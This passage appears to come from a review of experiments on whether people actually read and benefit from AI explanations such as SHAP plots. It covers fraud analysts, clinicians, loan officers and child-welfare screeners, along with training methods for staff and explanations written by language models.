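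In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered once with the model's confidence score and again after seeing the SHAP values. Their accuracy was 59% before and 61% after, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. This is stronger evidence of no useful effect than the fraud experiments provide, but the task was easier and had only five inputs.

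The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP. They judged predictions about school mathematics results from 13 inputs. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or reported mental effort.

SHAP values changed what participants paid attention to, but did not lead to measurably better decisions. For one pupil, the SHAP values showed that wanting to go on to higher education had a large effect on the prediction. Participants mentioned this ambition in 8 of 27 answers when they had SHAP values and in 1 of 17 when they did not.

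According to reports written after the first experiment, students relied most on the facts about the person and then on the model's confidence score. If a SHAP value seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the score up or down. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying because confidence scores are often unreliable. A model may be right about far fewer than 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. In online experiments with loan applications, stated confidence also affected decisions more clearly than explanations did.

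### Clinicians who accept advice and clinicians who decide well

Researchers often build explanations into medical models without testing how clinicians use them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP, few of which connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

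Clinicians who comment on SHAP plots often like them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised the colours and bars, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience. One said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several needed a brief explanation of the labels.

Whether clinicians rely on a model appropriately is a better test of an explanation than whether they like it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw a model's estimate, and then also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with the model's training images.

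| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Age estimates aren't simply right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was further away. For example, if the true age is 200 days and the clinician first says 180, moving towards a model estimate of 195 is appropriate, but moving towards 230 is over-reliance. The explanation had no significant effect on this measure, on agreement with the model, or on the average error.

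The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days on average. Clinicians who copied it would have had a smaller error than the group's average of 14.3 days without understanding any of the explanations, so the smaller errors don't show that clinicians could recognise the model's mistakes.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations helped them tended to improve more. This contrasts with the fraud analysts, whose confidence poorly predicted their results, but it is based on only ten people who gave their opinions after the task. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Sonographers also don't train to estimate fetal age by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their normal work.

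The most favourable result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the AI's prediction alone and with the prediction plus an explanation. Adding the explanation raised their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, and the sample is much larger than in the fraud and ultrasound studies.

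Even in this study, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning, and a doctor can check a statement about a lesion's appearance by looking at the image. A loan officer has no equivalent way to check a predicted risk of default, so the gain may not carry over to SHAP plots of credit scores.

Explanations can also slow clinicians down. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on clinical decision support, the average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and visual explanations combined. Participants took about as long over incorrect explanations as over correct ones, which suggests that the incorrect ones didn't make them stop and investigate. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant slowdown from explanations in their study.

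### Money-laundering investigators and loan officers

Evidence on money-laundering investigators consists mainly of their opinions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The system first showed analysts a risk score with a SHAP waterfall plot, but they found the plots slow to interpret. One input, "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", had a SHAP value of +0.34. The developers then added language-model summaries that described such an input as a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term pattern.

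Analysts said the summaries helped them decide more quickly whether to investigate an alert. Their complaint about the plots seems reasonable, since a person can't judge whether an input matters without knowing what it means. But the developers report no controlled comparison of decisions, so the feedback doesn't show whether analysts caught more mules or cleared more innocent customers.

*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) compared two types of explanation with 24 professionals in a simulated review of suspicious cryptocurrency activity. The professionals preferred explanations that followed the path of the money over lists of important features, which left them to work out a suspect's intentions themselves. The researchers concluded that path explanations made the system ready for audits, but the only results they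 give for this are ratings.

Two field studies of lending measure real decisions, but neither tests whether explanations help staff make better ones. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders that relied heavily on a machine-generated credit model. They let some lenders adjust the model with their own judgement and compared them with lenders that could not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines small-business loans at a financial technology company where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. It treats the officers' departures from the recommendation as their contribution. Both studies can help a bank decide how much freedom to give its staff to adjust or override a model.

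No field study appears to isolate how explanations, or training in reading them, affect the real decisions of loan officers, public-agency caseworkers or money-laundering investigators. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is a registered randomised trial designed to compare the performance of loan officers who have an AI assistant trained on the bank's past lending with that of officers who don't. The trial could also test explanations if a third group had the same assistant with reasons attached to its advice.

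## Evidence that explanations are displayed but not read

The three fraud analysts lost about as much revenue with random explanations as with genuine ones, which would make sense if they paid little attention to either. But their decisions alone can't show whether they read the explanations. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes the same point about medical images, where neither users' ratings nor their final answers show whether they went back to the evidence. To find out whether people read explanations, researchers have to time them, track their eyes, count their clicks, or hide something in the text that a reader would notice.

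### A check that 87% of people missed

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare types of explanation, assuming that participants would look at all of them in detail, but found that people may read very little of them. Participants recruited online judged whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that those at risk could get extra help. For each student, they saw facts such as grades, family background and unpaid fees, made a first decision, saw the AI's suggestion, and decided again. The suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students. Participants weren't told after each case whether their answer was right.

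The analysis covers 283 people, of whom 72 saw the suggestion alone. The others also saw how much each fact had counted towards it, shown as coloured highlights in the student's data (74 people), a bar chart (63) or a text (74). In the later round, which tested the chart and the text, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check in the final questionnaire, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

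Spillner and colleagues also report that people spent under 5 seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. But they timed the whole second decision, and the figure may include people who had no explanation to read. The comparison between groups is more informative. People took about 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart, and 4 times as long with the text. Even so, most people who saw the text probably skimmed it, because the sample text has about 250 words, which most adults need around a minute to read, and the average second decision across all groups took 13 seconds.

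### What the missed check shows

The 87% comes from a case that gave people little reason to read the explanation. It was the easiest of the 15, and everyone who reached the check had already chosen the right answer and then seen the AI agree. Across the whole experiment, people spent only about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong. The researchers also came to think they had hidden it too well. The participants were paid online and had no real student to help. A bank therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many of its loan officers ignore a plot, especially one that comes with advice they disagree with.

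At work, however, staff and model will often agree, and when both make the same mistake, the explanation may be the only thing on the screen that could prompt a second look. If the officer at the invented lender had not seen the letter about the repaid debt, she would have relied on the same out-of-date record as the model and agreed with the refusal. She would then have had no particular reason to look at the plot, which might have led her to check the debt.

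The participants who missed the check were not just clicking at random. Accuracy rose from 65.5% on first decisions to 72.3% after the AI's suggestion, and quick answers were as good as slow ones.

| Time taken | First decision correct | Second decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

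The slowest second decisions were the least accurate, probably because people lingered over hard cases. This doesn't mean that reading made anyone worse.

It is also unclear whether the explanations contributed to the rise in accuracy. Spillner and colleagues pool all four groups and do not report accuracy separately for the 72 people who saw no explanation, who may have improved just as much. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 73.3%. In the small experiment described earlier, which showed the AI's answer before the explanation, the whole gain came from the answer.

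When the AI contradicted someone's first answer, the explanations did make that person more likely to switch. The text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and the bar chart by about 4.9, although both estimates are very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the text runs from 2.0 to 21.7). Among people with no experience of AI who saw the text, 77% switched when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. A long text thus moved inexperienced people towards the AI's answer almost regardless of whether it was right. Perhaps they took a detailed explanation as a good sign and didn't examine what it said.

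### Eye tracking and click logs

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to compare two displays of AI advice on hospital shift plans, one with an explanation and one without. Judging by the reported statistics, it had only about 16 participants. The median participant spent 23.7% of their viewing time on the area with the advice when there was an explanation, and 18.8% when there wasn't. With the explanation, participants also looked less at the shift plan itself, which the paper attributes to a reduced need to check it by hand. But the explanation may instead have drawn their eyes away from the only place where they could have seen that the advice was wrong.

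In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated intensive care unit looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones and stopped them more often. However, they paid no more attention to the explanations of unsafe recommendations than to those of safe ones.

Logs from software in daily use show how often people open information that they must click to see. In *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, family doctors saw 3,848 notifications over nine months and clicked on 188 (5%) to open the information and advice. Use was highest in the first month and then steadily declined. Some doctors never clicked, while others opened nearly every notification, so the 5% average describes few of them well.

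*Use and acceptability of an asthma diagnosis clinical decision support system* reports usage logs for an asthma tool in Scottish practices in 2022. Of 94 clinicians, 75 opened the tool, 313 times in all, but only 25 opened its diagnostic recommendations, 122 times in all. Recommendations were therefore opened in 39% of sessions. However, clinicians had the tool calculate a probability of asthma only 165 times, and the 122 openings equal 74% of that number. The log does not count views of SHAP plots or similar explanations, and no published log appears to show how often loan officers or fraud analysts open them.

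*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) asked six users of a tutoring system why they had never opened the explanations of its hints, and they said that the hints were clear enough or that they had not wanted an explanation. Having to click may also put people off. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), students who scored low on need for cognition and conscientiousness were shown the first page of an explanation automatically. They went on to open more pages, and looked at them for longer, than similar students who had to open the first page themselves.

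### Empty explanations that satisfy people

Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether people have taken anything in. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but for fewer years. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each.

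A third of them also got an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run, which they could already tell from the answer. Everyone then took a test on ten new scenarios without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

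| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| none | 2.87 years |
| placebic | 3.05 years |
| informative | 2.52 years |

People who saw informative explanations made smaller errors than those who saw placebic ones (p = 0.0025). They also made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). They did earn significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations. The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The placebic group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected any explanation to please people more than none.

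An earlier experiment with chess puzzles had much the same result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) told some players that a move was the most advantageous and told others which pieces it attacked. Players who were told which pieces the move attacked got better test scores, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. This evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

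The explanations in both experiments taught people a task rather than describing a model's prediction, so they differ somewhat from a SHAP plot. But the test scores could have differed only if a fair number of people had read the explanations. These participants had a test to take, whereas people in the drop-out experiment did not have to remember what an explanation said.

### Skipping as a way to save effort

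Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking the advice against what they would gain by catching a mistake. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many will accept the advice.

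The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Highlighting made no measurable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone was hard and tracing the highlighted route was much easier. When the explanation gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong advice about as often as with no explanation. People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

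The most striking result came when the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed the wrong advice, but only 15 people saw that version. Based on their account, the researchers had also expected highlighting to help in medium mazes, but it did not.

A loan officer who skips a SHAP plot may be behaving sensibly, since the plot can't confirm a predicted risk of default. Some hospital staff reason similarly. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians who used a score that warns of a patient's deterioration said they needed no detailed explanation of it, because it was only one part of their assessment.

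Skipping explanations may be sensible for the officer, who saves effort, but bad for the applicant, who is harmed by a wrong refusal. At the invented rates used earlier, staff who looked at every explanation instead of half would correct about 6.3 more errors per 1,000 applications. If each plot takes 20 seconds, the extra 500 plots take 2.8 hours, or about 26 minutes for each additional error corrected. A bank might consider that time worthwhile for mortgages but not for small overdrafts. This estimate excludes any good advice that staff reject because of the extra reading.

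### Making people think first

Others see skipping explanations as a failure of attention that the design of the display should prevent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general habit of following the AI or not. They tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that interrupt this habit. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

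The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI was right 75% of the time. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

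Forcing functions clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. People found the forcing designs more complex. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and those people trusted and liked them less than the ordinary designs.

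The forcing functions may not have worked by getting people to read the explanations. Every group that saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues did not measure how closely anyone looked at it. People who had to decide first may have followed wrong advice less often simply because they already had their own answer.

The drop-out experiment gives more reason for doubt, because everyone in that analysis decided first and 87% of those tested still missed the hidden instruction. Deciding first may even encourage people to skip the explanation, since they can see at once whether the AI agrees with them. It can also make them reluctant to change their minds. The longer participants had spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to switch, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time.

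The two accounts overlap more than the papers' recommendations suggest, and Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing functions as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes. For an employer, the accounts differ in what to pay for. If staff skip explanations because checking them is hard, a clearer display should help and add little work per case. If they skip them out of habit, the employer has to slow them down, and a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 applications adds more than eight hours of work. Neither study involved staff at work, so an employer would have to try both approaches.

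### How an employer could find out

A stored explanation shows that the software produced it, but not that anyone read it. To find out whether staff read explanations, an employer could plant false ones, record how long staff keep them open, or count how often staff override advice known to be wrong. No employer appears to have published results from such checks.

A *planted explanation* tests whether staff read the plot, much like the hidden instruction in the drop-out experiment. The plot might show a missed payment for an applicant whose file has none, and the officer should report the mismatch. Closed cases are safest, because a false reason must never end up in a real refusal letter. Plants should appear both in cases where the officer is likely to agree with the model and in cases where she isn't, because results from one kind are weak evidence about the other. An officer who misses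 the plant may have read the plot but misunderstood it, so asking her which input counted most would help to distinguish misunderstanding from not reading.

Using only a few plants also makes the estimates imprecise. If an officer misses four plants out of five, her true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Staff can warn one another about the plants, or protect themselves by reporting every plot that looks slightly odd. If they learn that some explanations are deliberately false, they may stop believing the real ones.

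Records of how long an explanation stays open are easier to collect, but they are better evidence that staff did not read it than that they did. Nobody reads 250 words in five seconds, but a plot left open for two minutes may have been open while the officer answered the phone. If the software displays the plot automatically, the log will record every explanation as opened. Short times can also be a sign of skill. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, which tracked the gaze of 23 dermatologists, those with more experience looked at fewer points in the image, both with explanations (a correlation of −0.61) and without. A webcam version of the study found no significant link. Staff could meet a minimum viewing time by leaving the window open, and the rule would mostly penalise experts.

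Override rates on known errors come closest to what the employer cares about, and they can differ greatly between colleagues. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with AI marks. Two of them each accepted 8.3% of the AI's false alarms and the third accepted 66.7%, which is consistent with 1, 1 and 8 out of 12. The third was also the fastest reader, and accepted 99% of the AI's correct findings, while the others accepted only 83% and 85%. An employer who looked only at false alarms would miss this second difference. An officer could also score better on that measure by overriding more of everything, so the employer has to count overrides of correct advice as well.

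Even if loan officers often override bad advice, that doesn't prove they read the explanation, since an officer may reject the advice because of something the applicant told her. Lenders also can't tell which of their refusals were errors, so to measure how often officers override bad advice, they would have to use cases with a deliberate mistake in the record.

An employer could avoid some of these problems by hiding the explanation in a random half of such cases. If staff catch as many errors without it, the display is not helping them do so, whether they read it or not. But the comparison needs many cases. If staff corrected 6 errors in 100 with the explanation, as in the invented example, and none in 100 without it, the difference would be only just statistically significant.

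## How staff are taught, and whether plain text can replace teaching

If checks like these show that loan officers open the plot but misread it, their employer can teach them to read it or have software describe it in words. Teaching takes working hours and has to be repeated for every new recruit. A language model can describe a plot in about 15 seconds for less than two US cents, so text looks cheaper, provided it works as well as teaching.

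### The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County

Since 2016, a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and their supervisors decide which reports of suspected child abuse and neglect to put first. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) draw on their earlier interviews with these workers and on-site observations. After more than five years with the tool, the workers had had little or no chance to learn about it or how to use it well, which made it harder for them to judge when to rely on its predictions.

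The model's time frame also differed from the screeners'. Screeners want to know whether a child is safe now, whereas the model predicts recorded events much further in the future that serve as proxies for the risk itself. The designers intended the tool to complement the screeners' attention to immediate danger, but the screeners were unsure how to combine the two.

Suppose a caller says that a three-year-old is alone in a flat, and the family's score is low. The score may be accurate as a long-term prediction but irrelevant to whether someone should go there tonight. A SHAP plot would not help the screener, however well she read it, because it would explain how the model reached the score, and she needs to know what to use the score for. Interviews show that a course for these workers would have to cover this first, though they can't show how many decisions training would have improved.

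### Working backwards from the job

Kawakami and colleagues propose a framework for such training from the learning sciences. Its core is *backward design*, which Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe developed in response to teachers' habit of concentrating on how to teach instead of on what students should learn. Kawakami and colleagues see a similar habit among explanation researchers, who often invent a technique and then ask whether anyone finds it useful.

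A trainer who works backwards starts with an objective, such as recognising cases where the model is less reliable, and then chooses a measure, which is something an observer could see the learner do differently. The trainer chooses the activity last, and decides what to revise based on results from real use. For the invented lender, the objective might be that officers recognise when they can't use a plot to tell an applicant what to change. The measure could be whether an officer who is asked what to change reruns the model or simply subtracts the SHAP value. A bank that starts by buying a course will probably test whatever the course covered, such as the definition of a Shapley value, which loan officers don't need to memorise.

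Kawakami and colleagues say that workers, community members and agency leaders should all help to set the objectives and measures. Under existing measures, decisions were compared with the outcome the tool was built to predict, which makes sense only if workers should learn to act as the tool would. A screener who sent help to the child alone in the flat could get a bad mark because the long-term event never happened, even though the visit may have prevented it.

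Kawakami and colleagues sketched two training activities for the screeners, practising decisions on old cases and guessing the tool's score. They did not plan to develop the training fully or use it for this tool, and they expected their work with the staff to reveal a need for fundamentally different tools. That seems logically right to me, because a course can teach screeners that the score doesn't measure immediate danger but can't give them a score that does.

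### Five ways to teach a plot

*Guided reading* teaches the conventions of the chart, which have to be explained because nobody can work them out just by being careful. The trainer goes through one plot with the group in a fixed order. They establish what the output is and whether the scale shows percentages or log-odds, then find the base value and ask whose average it is. Next they follow the bars up from the bottom and check that the total matches the prediction. The trainer draws in the refusal line by hand, because the plot may not show it. The exercise should stop people from reading 0.84 on a log-odds scale as 84%, taking red to mean "bad", or treating the running total of 42.5% as somebody's risk.

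Even careful readers tend to believe that a plot shows what would happen if an input changed. *Worked examples with questions* can correct this better than a warning. The trainer solves one case aloud, then gives learners a similar one and asks them to justify each step. The two invented lenders with identical SHAP plots make a good example. Learners look at both plots and predict what happens if the applicant clears the debt. The trainer then reruns the models and only one lender approves the loan, so learners see that the plots didn't contain the answer. The trainer should also ask some questions that the plot can answer, or learners will start replying "you can't tell" to everything.

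In *score guessing*, the second of the Allegheny sketches, the learner reads the facts of a case, guesses the score and immediately sees how close the guess was. A loan officer who has seen the plot with 17.5 points for high debt might guess 42.5% for an applicant who has only the missed payment, when the model's score is 20%. An error of 22.5 points is hard to dismiss, and after a few more rounds the officer may notice that the two inputs affect the score more together than separately. The exercise also lowers the confidence of people who think they understand the model, as the test results did for the imaginary lenders in Chromik and colleagues' study. With 40 inputs, though, an officer could learn only rough tendencies. Someone who guesses every score correctly can predict the model's output but still doesn't know whether that output is right.

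*Practice on known errors* addresses over-reliance directly. The officer decides on a closed case, sees the model's advice and the plot, decides again, and then learns the right answer. The set also needs cases in which the advice was right, because officers who see only errors will learn to override everything. If the model is wrong in one application in ten, a realistic set of 20 contains only two errors, which is too few to learn from. But officers who practise on a set that is half errors may leave expecting every second recommendation to be wrong. The trainer can use the larger share of errors but tell officers the real error rate, and repeat it at the end.

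Trainers also have to decide what counts as the right answer in a practice case. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the safest practice cases contain a mistake in the record, such as another customer's missed payment. In the Allegheny sketch, workers practise on real historical data and get immediate feedback, which would depend on whether the trainer judged their decisions by the tool's long-term target or by the child's immediate safety.

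The last method, *instruction on what the model does not see*, needs no chart. The trainer hands out a list of the model's inputs, with the age of each record and a plain statement of what the score predicts and over what period. The officers write down facts missing from the list that they often learn from applicants, and agree on what to do when one comes up. Of the five methods, only this one would help with the applicant who has just lost a job, whose plot looks sensible, and it would also have given the Allegheny screeners the fact they most needed.

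### A session for a compliance officer

The following session is an untested illustration. It takes about 45 minutes and uses the invented lender's refusal of the applicant with high debt and a missed payment. The officer has the waterfall plot, the letter, the application file, and a trainer who can rerun the model. The session starts with ten minutes of guided reading, followed by these four questions.

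| Question | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plot starts at 30%. Whose risk is that? | The average over the lender's reference population. | An applicant with neither problem. (That risk is 10%.) |
| What would this applicant's risk be if the debt were not high? | The plot does not show it. A rerun gives 20%. | 42.5%, which is 60% minus the 17.5 points for debt. |
| The letter gives two reasons, high debt and a missed payment. A second analysis of the same refusal gives only high debt. Is one of them wrong? | Not necessarily. Find out which comparison group each one used. | Yes, the second analysis has left out a reason. |
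| The attributions add up to exactly 60%. Does this confirm that the missed payment belongs to this applicant? | No. They would add up with a false record too, so check the file. | Yes, because an error in the data would spoil the total. |

The trainer works through the answers with the officer rather than just reading them out. For the second question, the officer watches the rerun and then sees the other lender's identical plot. For the third, the trainer compares the applicant with someone who was narrowly approved despite a missed payment, so high debt is the only reason left. For the fourth, the officer finishes by opening the file and looking for the name on the payment record.

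Each wrong answer points to a different misunderstanding, so the trainer knows what to go over again. The test would be a poor certificate, because if every question offered three answers, someone who guessed throughout would get at least three out of four right one time in nine. A bank that wanted to certify people would need to ask more questions, with new plots and numbers, some weeks after the session.

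### Text that people rate highly

The alternative to a training session is to give the officer a paragraph of explanation. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that generates one. A developer supplies readable names for the inputs, a description of each, the purpose of the model, the reader's language, and whether the reader is an expert. The package sends these to ChatGPT with the SHAP values and the plot, and displays the reply next to the plot.

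Five laypeople and two doctors tried the software on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests and personal details. They rated five statements, such as that the explanation was clear, from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the SHAP plot alone, 2.64 with a general description by ChatGPT, and 3.28 with the tailored text. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 in the same order, and they said they would prefer something short. Nobody checked whether the participants had understood the plot. Because only seven people took part, and they were rating software for its own developers, the study suggests little more than that the idea deserves a proper test.

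During the package's development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the base value with the prediction for the person, so Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions of both to their instructions. With the same mistake at the invented lender, an officer would be told that an applicant's risk was 30% when it was 60%.

In a published sample of the tailored text, ChatGPT wrote that one patient's high enzyme level may be due to alcohol use. Alcohol was not among the blood tests and personal details that the model used, so the remark came from ChatGPT's general knowledge. It may be medically reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding of the model. A loan officer who read "high debt, possibly due to gambling" would face the same problem, with worse consequences for the applicant.

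*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is a much larger study that also measured ratings. The researchers recruited 128 people online and showed them seven explanation charts, including SHAP and LIME plots. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers randomised which version came first. They had registered their plan in advance.

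| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both gains were statistically significant and were about the same among the 75 people who passed every attention check. An earlier round with 63 people and an older language model had similar results. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most, which is encouraging for non-technical staff. However, 59% of the participants said they used such tools at least weekly, so the group was not typical of beginners.

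The higher ratings may mean that the text helped people understand the charts, or only that it sounded logical enough to make them feel that they did. Truss and colleagues accept that their results fit both readings. Viewing times give some reason to doubt that the text improved understanding. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference small enough to be due to chance, even though one sample text has nearly 200 words. Some people probably skimmed, while others may have read the text in the time they would otherwise have spent puzzling over the chart.

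Trust may also have risen because of accuracy gains reported in the text, rather than anything in the chart. The researchers told the language model to include any known improvements in accuracy, so the text beside a picture of a faulty circuit board ended by saying that such pictures had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. For serious decisions, Truss and colleagues recommend also testing whether people understand the explanation, catch errors and rely on the model appropriately.

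### Whether text improves comprehension

The most favourable comprehension result comes from stories that a language model wrote from SHAP values. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes the experiment, by Martens and colleagues (2025). People who read the stories tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, by an objective measure, than people who saw the raw SHAP output, but their own decisions agreed with the model's no more or less often. General readers found the stories more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, which is a benefit only when the model is right.

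A conversation could in principle do better than a fixed paragraph, because people can ask about whatever confuses them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice. One group got only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a tool for changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model. Two more groups got the same explanations from a chat assistant by choosing questions from a menu. In one of these groups, the assistant steered people towards the inputs they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

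The tests don't support the abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menu-based assistants. On the objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all three.

For that measure, people named the three inputs that had most influenced their own decision, and He and colleagues compared these with the SHAP ranking. Someone who read the ranking perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. Disagreement probably doesn't explain the GPT-4 group's low score, though, because people in that group readily gave up their own answers.

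### Whether text improves decisions

The table shows what happened to the decisions. The middle two rows are averages over participants and cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat, steered | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong at first, then followed correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
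| Right at first, then resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people given no explanation kept their correct answer more than half the time. People using the GPT-4 assistant did so about one time in nine, significantly less often than those using the dashboard. All the explanations made people follow the AI more, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group reached the 70% it would have scored by always following the AI.

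He and colleagues think that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that fluent conversation strengthened it. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the GPT-4 group spent about an hour on ten applications and may have stopped challenging the advice. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten, so the figures for resisting wrong advice rest on at most three cases per person. The GPT-4 group was also added later and was not in the registered plan. Even so, the study gives banks no support for expecting a chatbot to make their officers more critical. The conversation is not the only cause of the problem, because the dashboard alone had already halved people's resistance to wrong advice.

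Keeping the text neutral may not prevent this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, which found that written explanations raised reliance but not accuracy, also compared writing styles. Its 320 participants predicted either incomes or school results. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while the others also read its reasons in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral text made people follow the prediction significantly more often than the prediction alone did. Extremely persuasive text had less effect on reliance, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing, and it slowed them down considerably.

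The text would have been hard for these participants to overlook, because it appeared word by word before they could answer. They also learned after each case whether they had been right. But the language model generated reasons for its own predictions, whereas a bank would want it to describe a SHAP plot of a separate credit model. A description tied to fixed numbers leaves less room to argue for a particular prediction.

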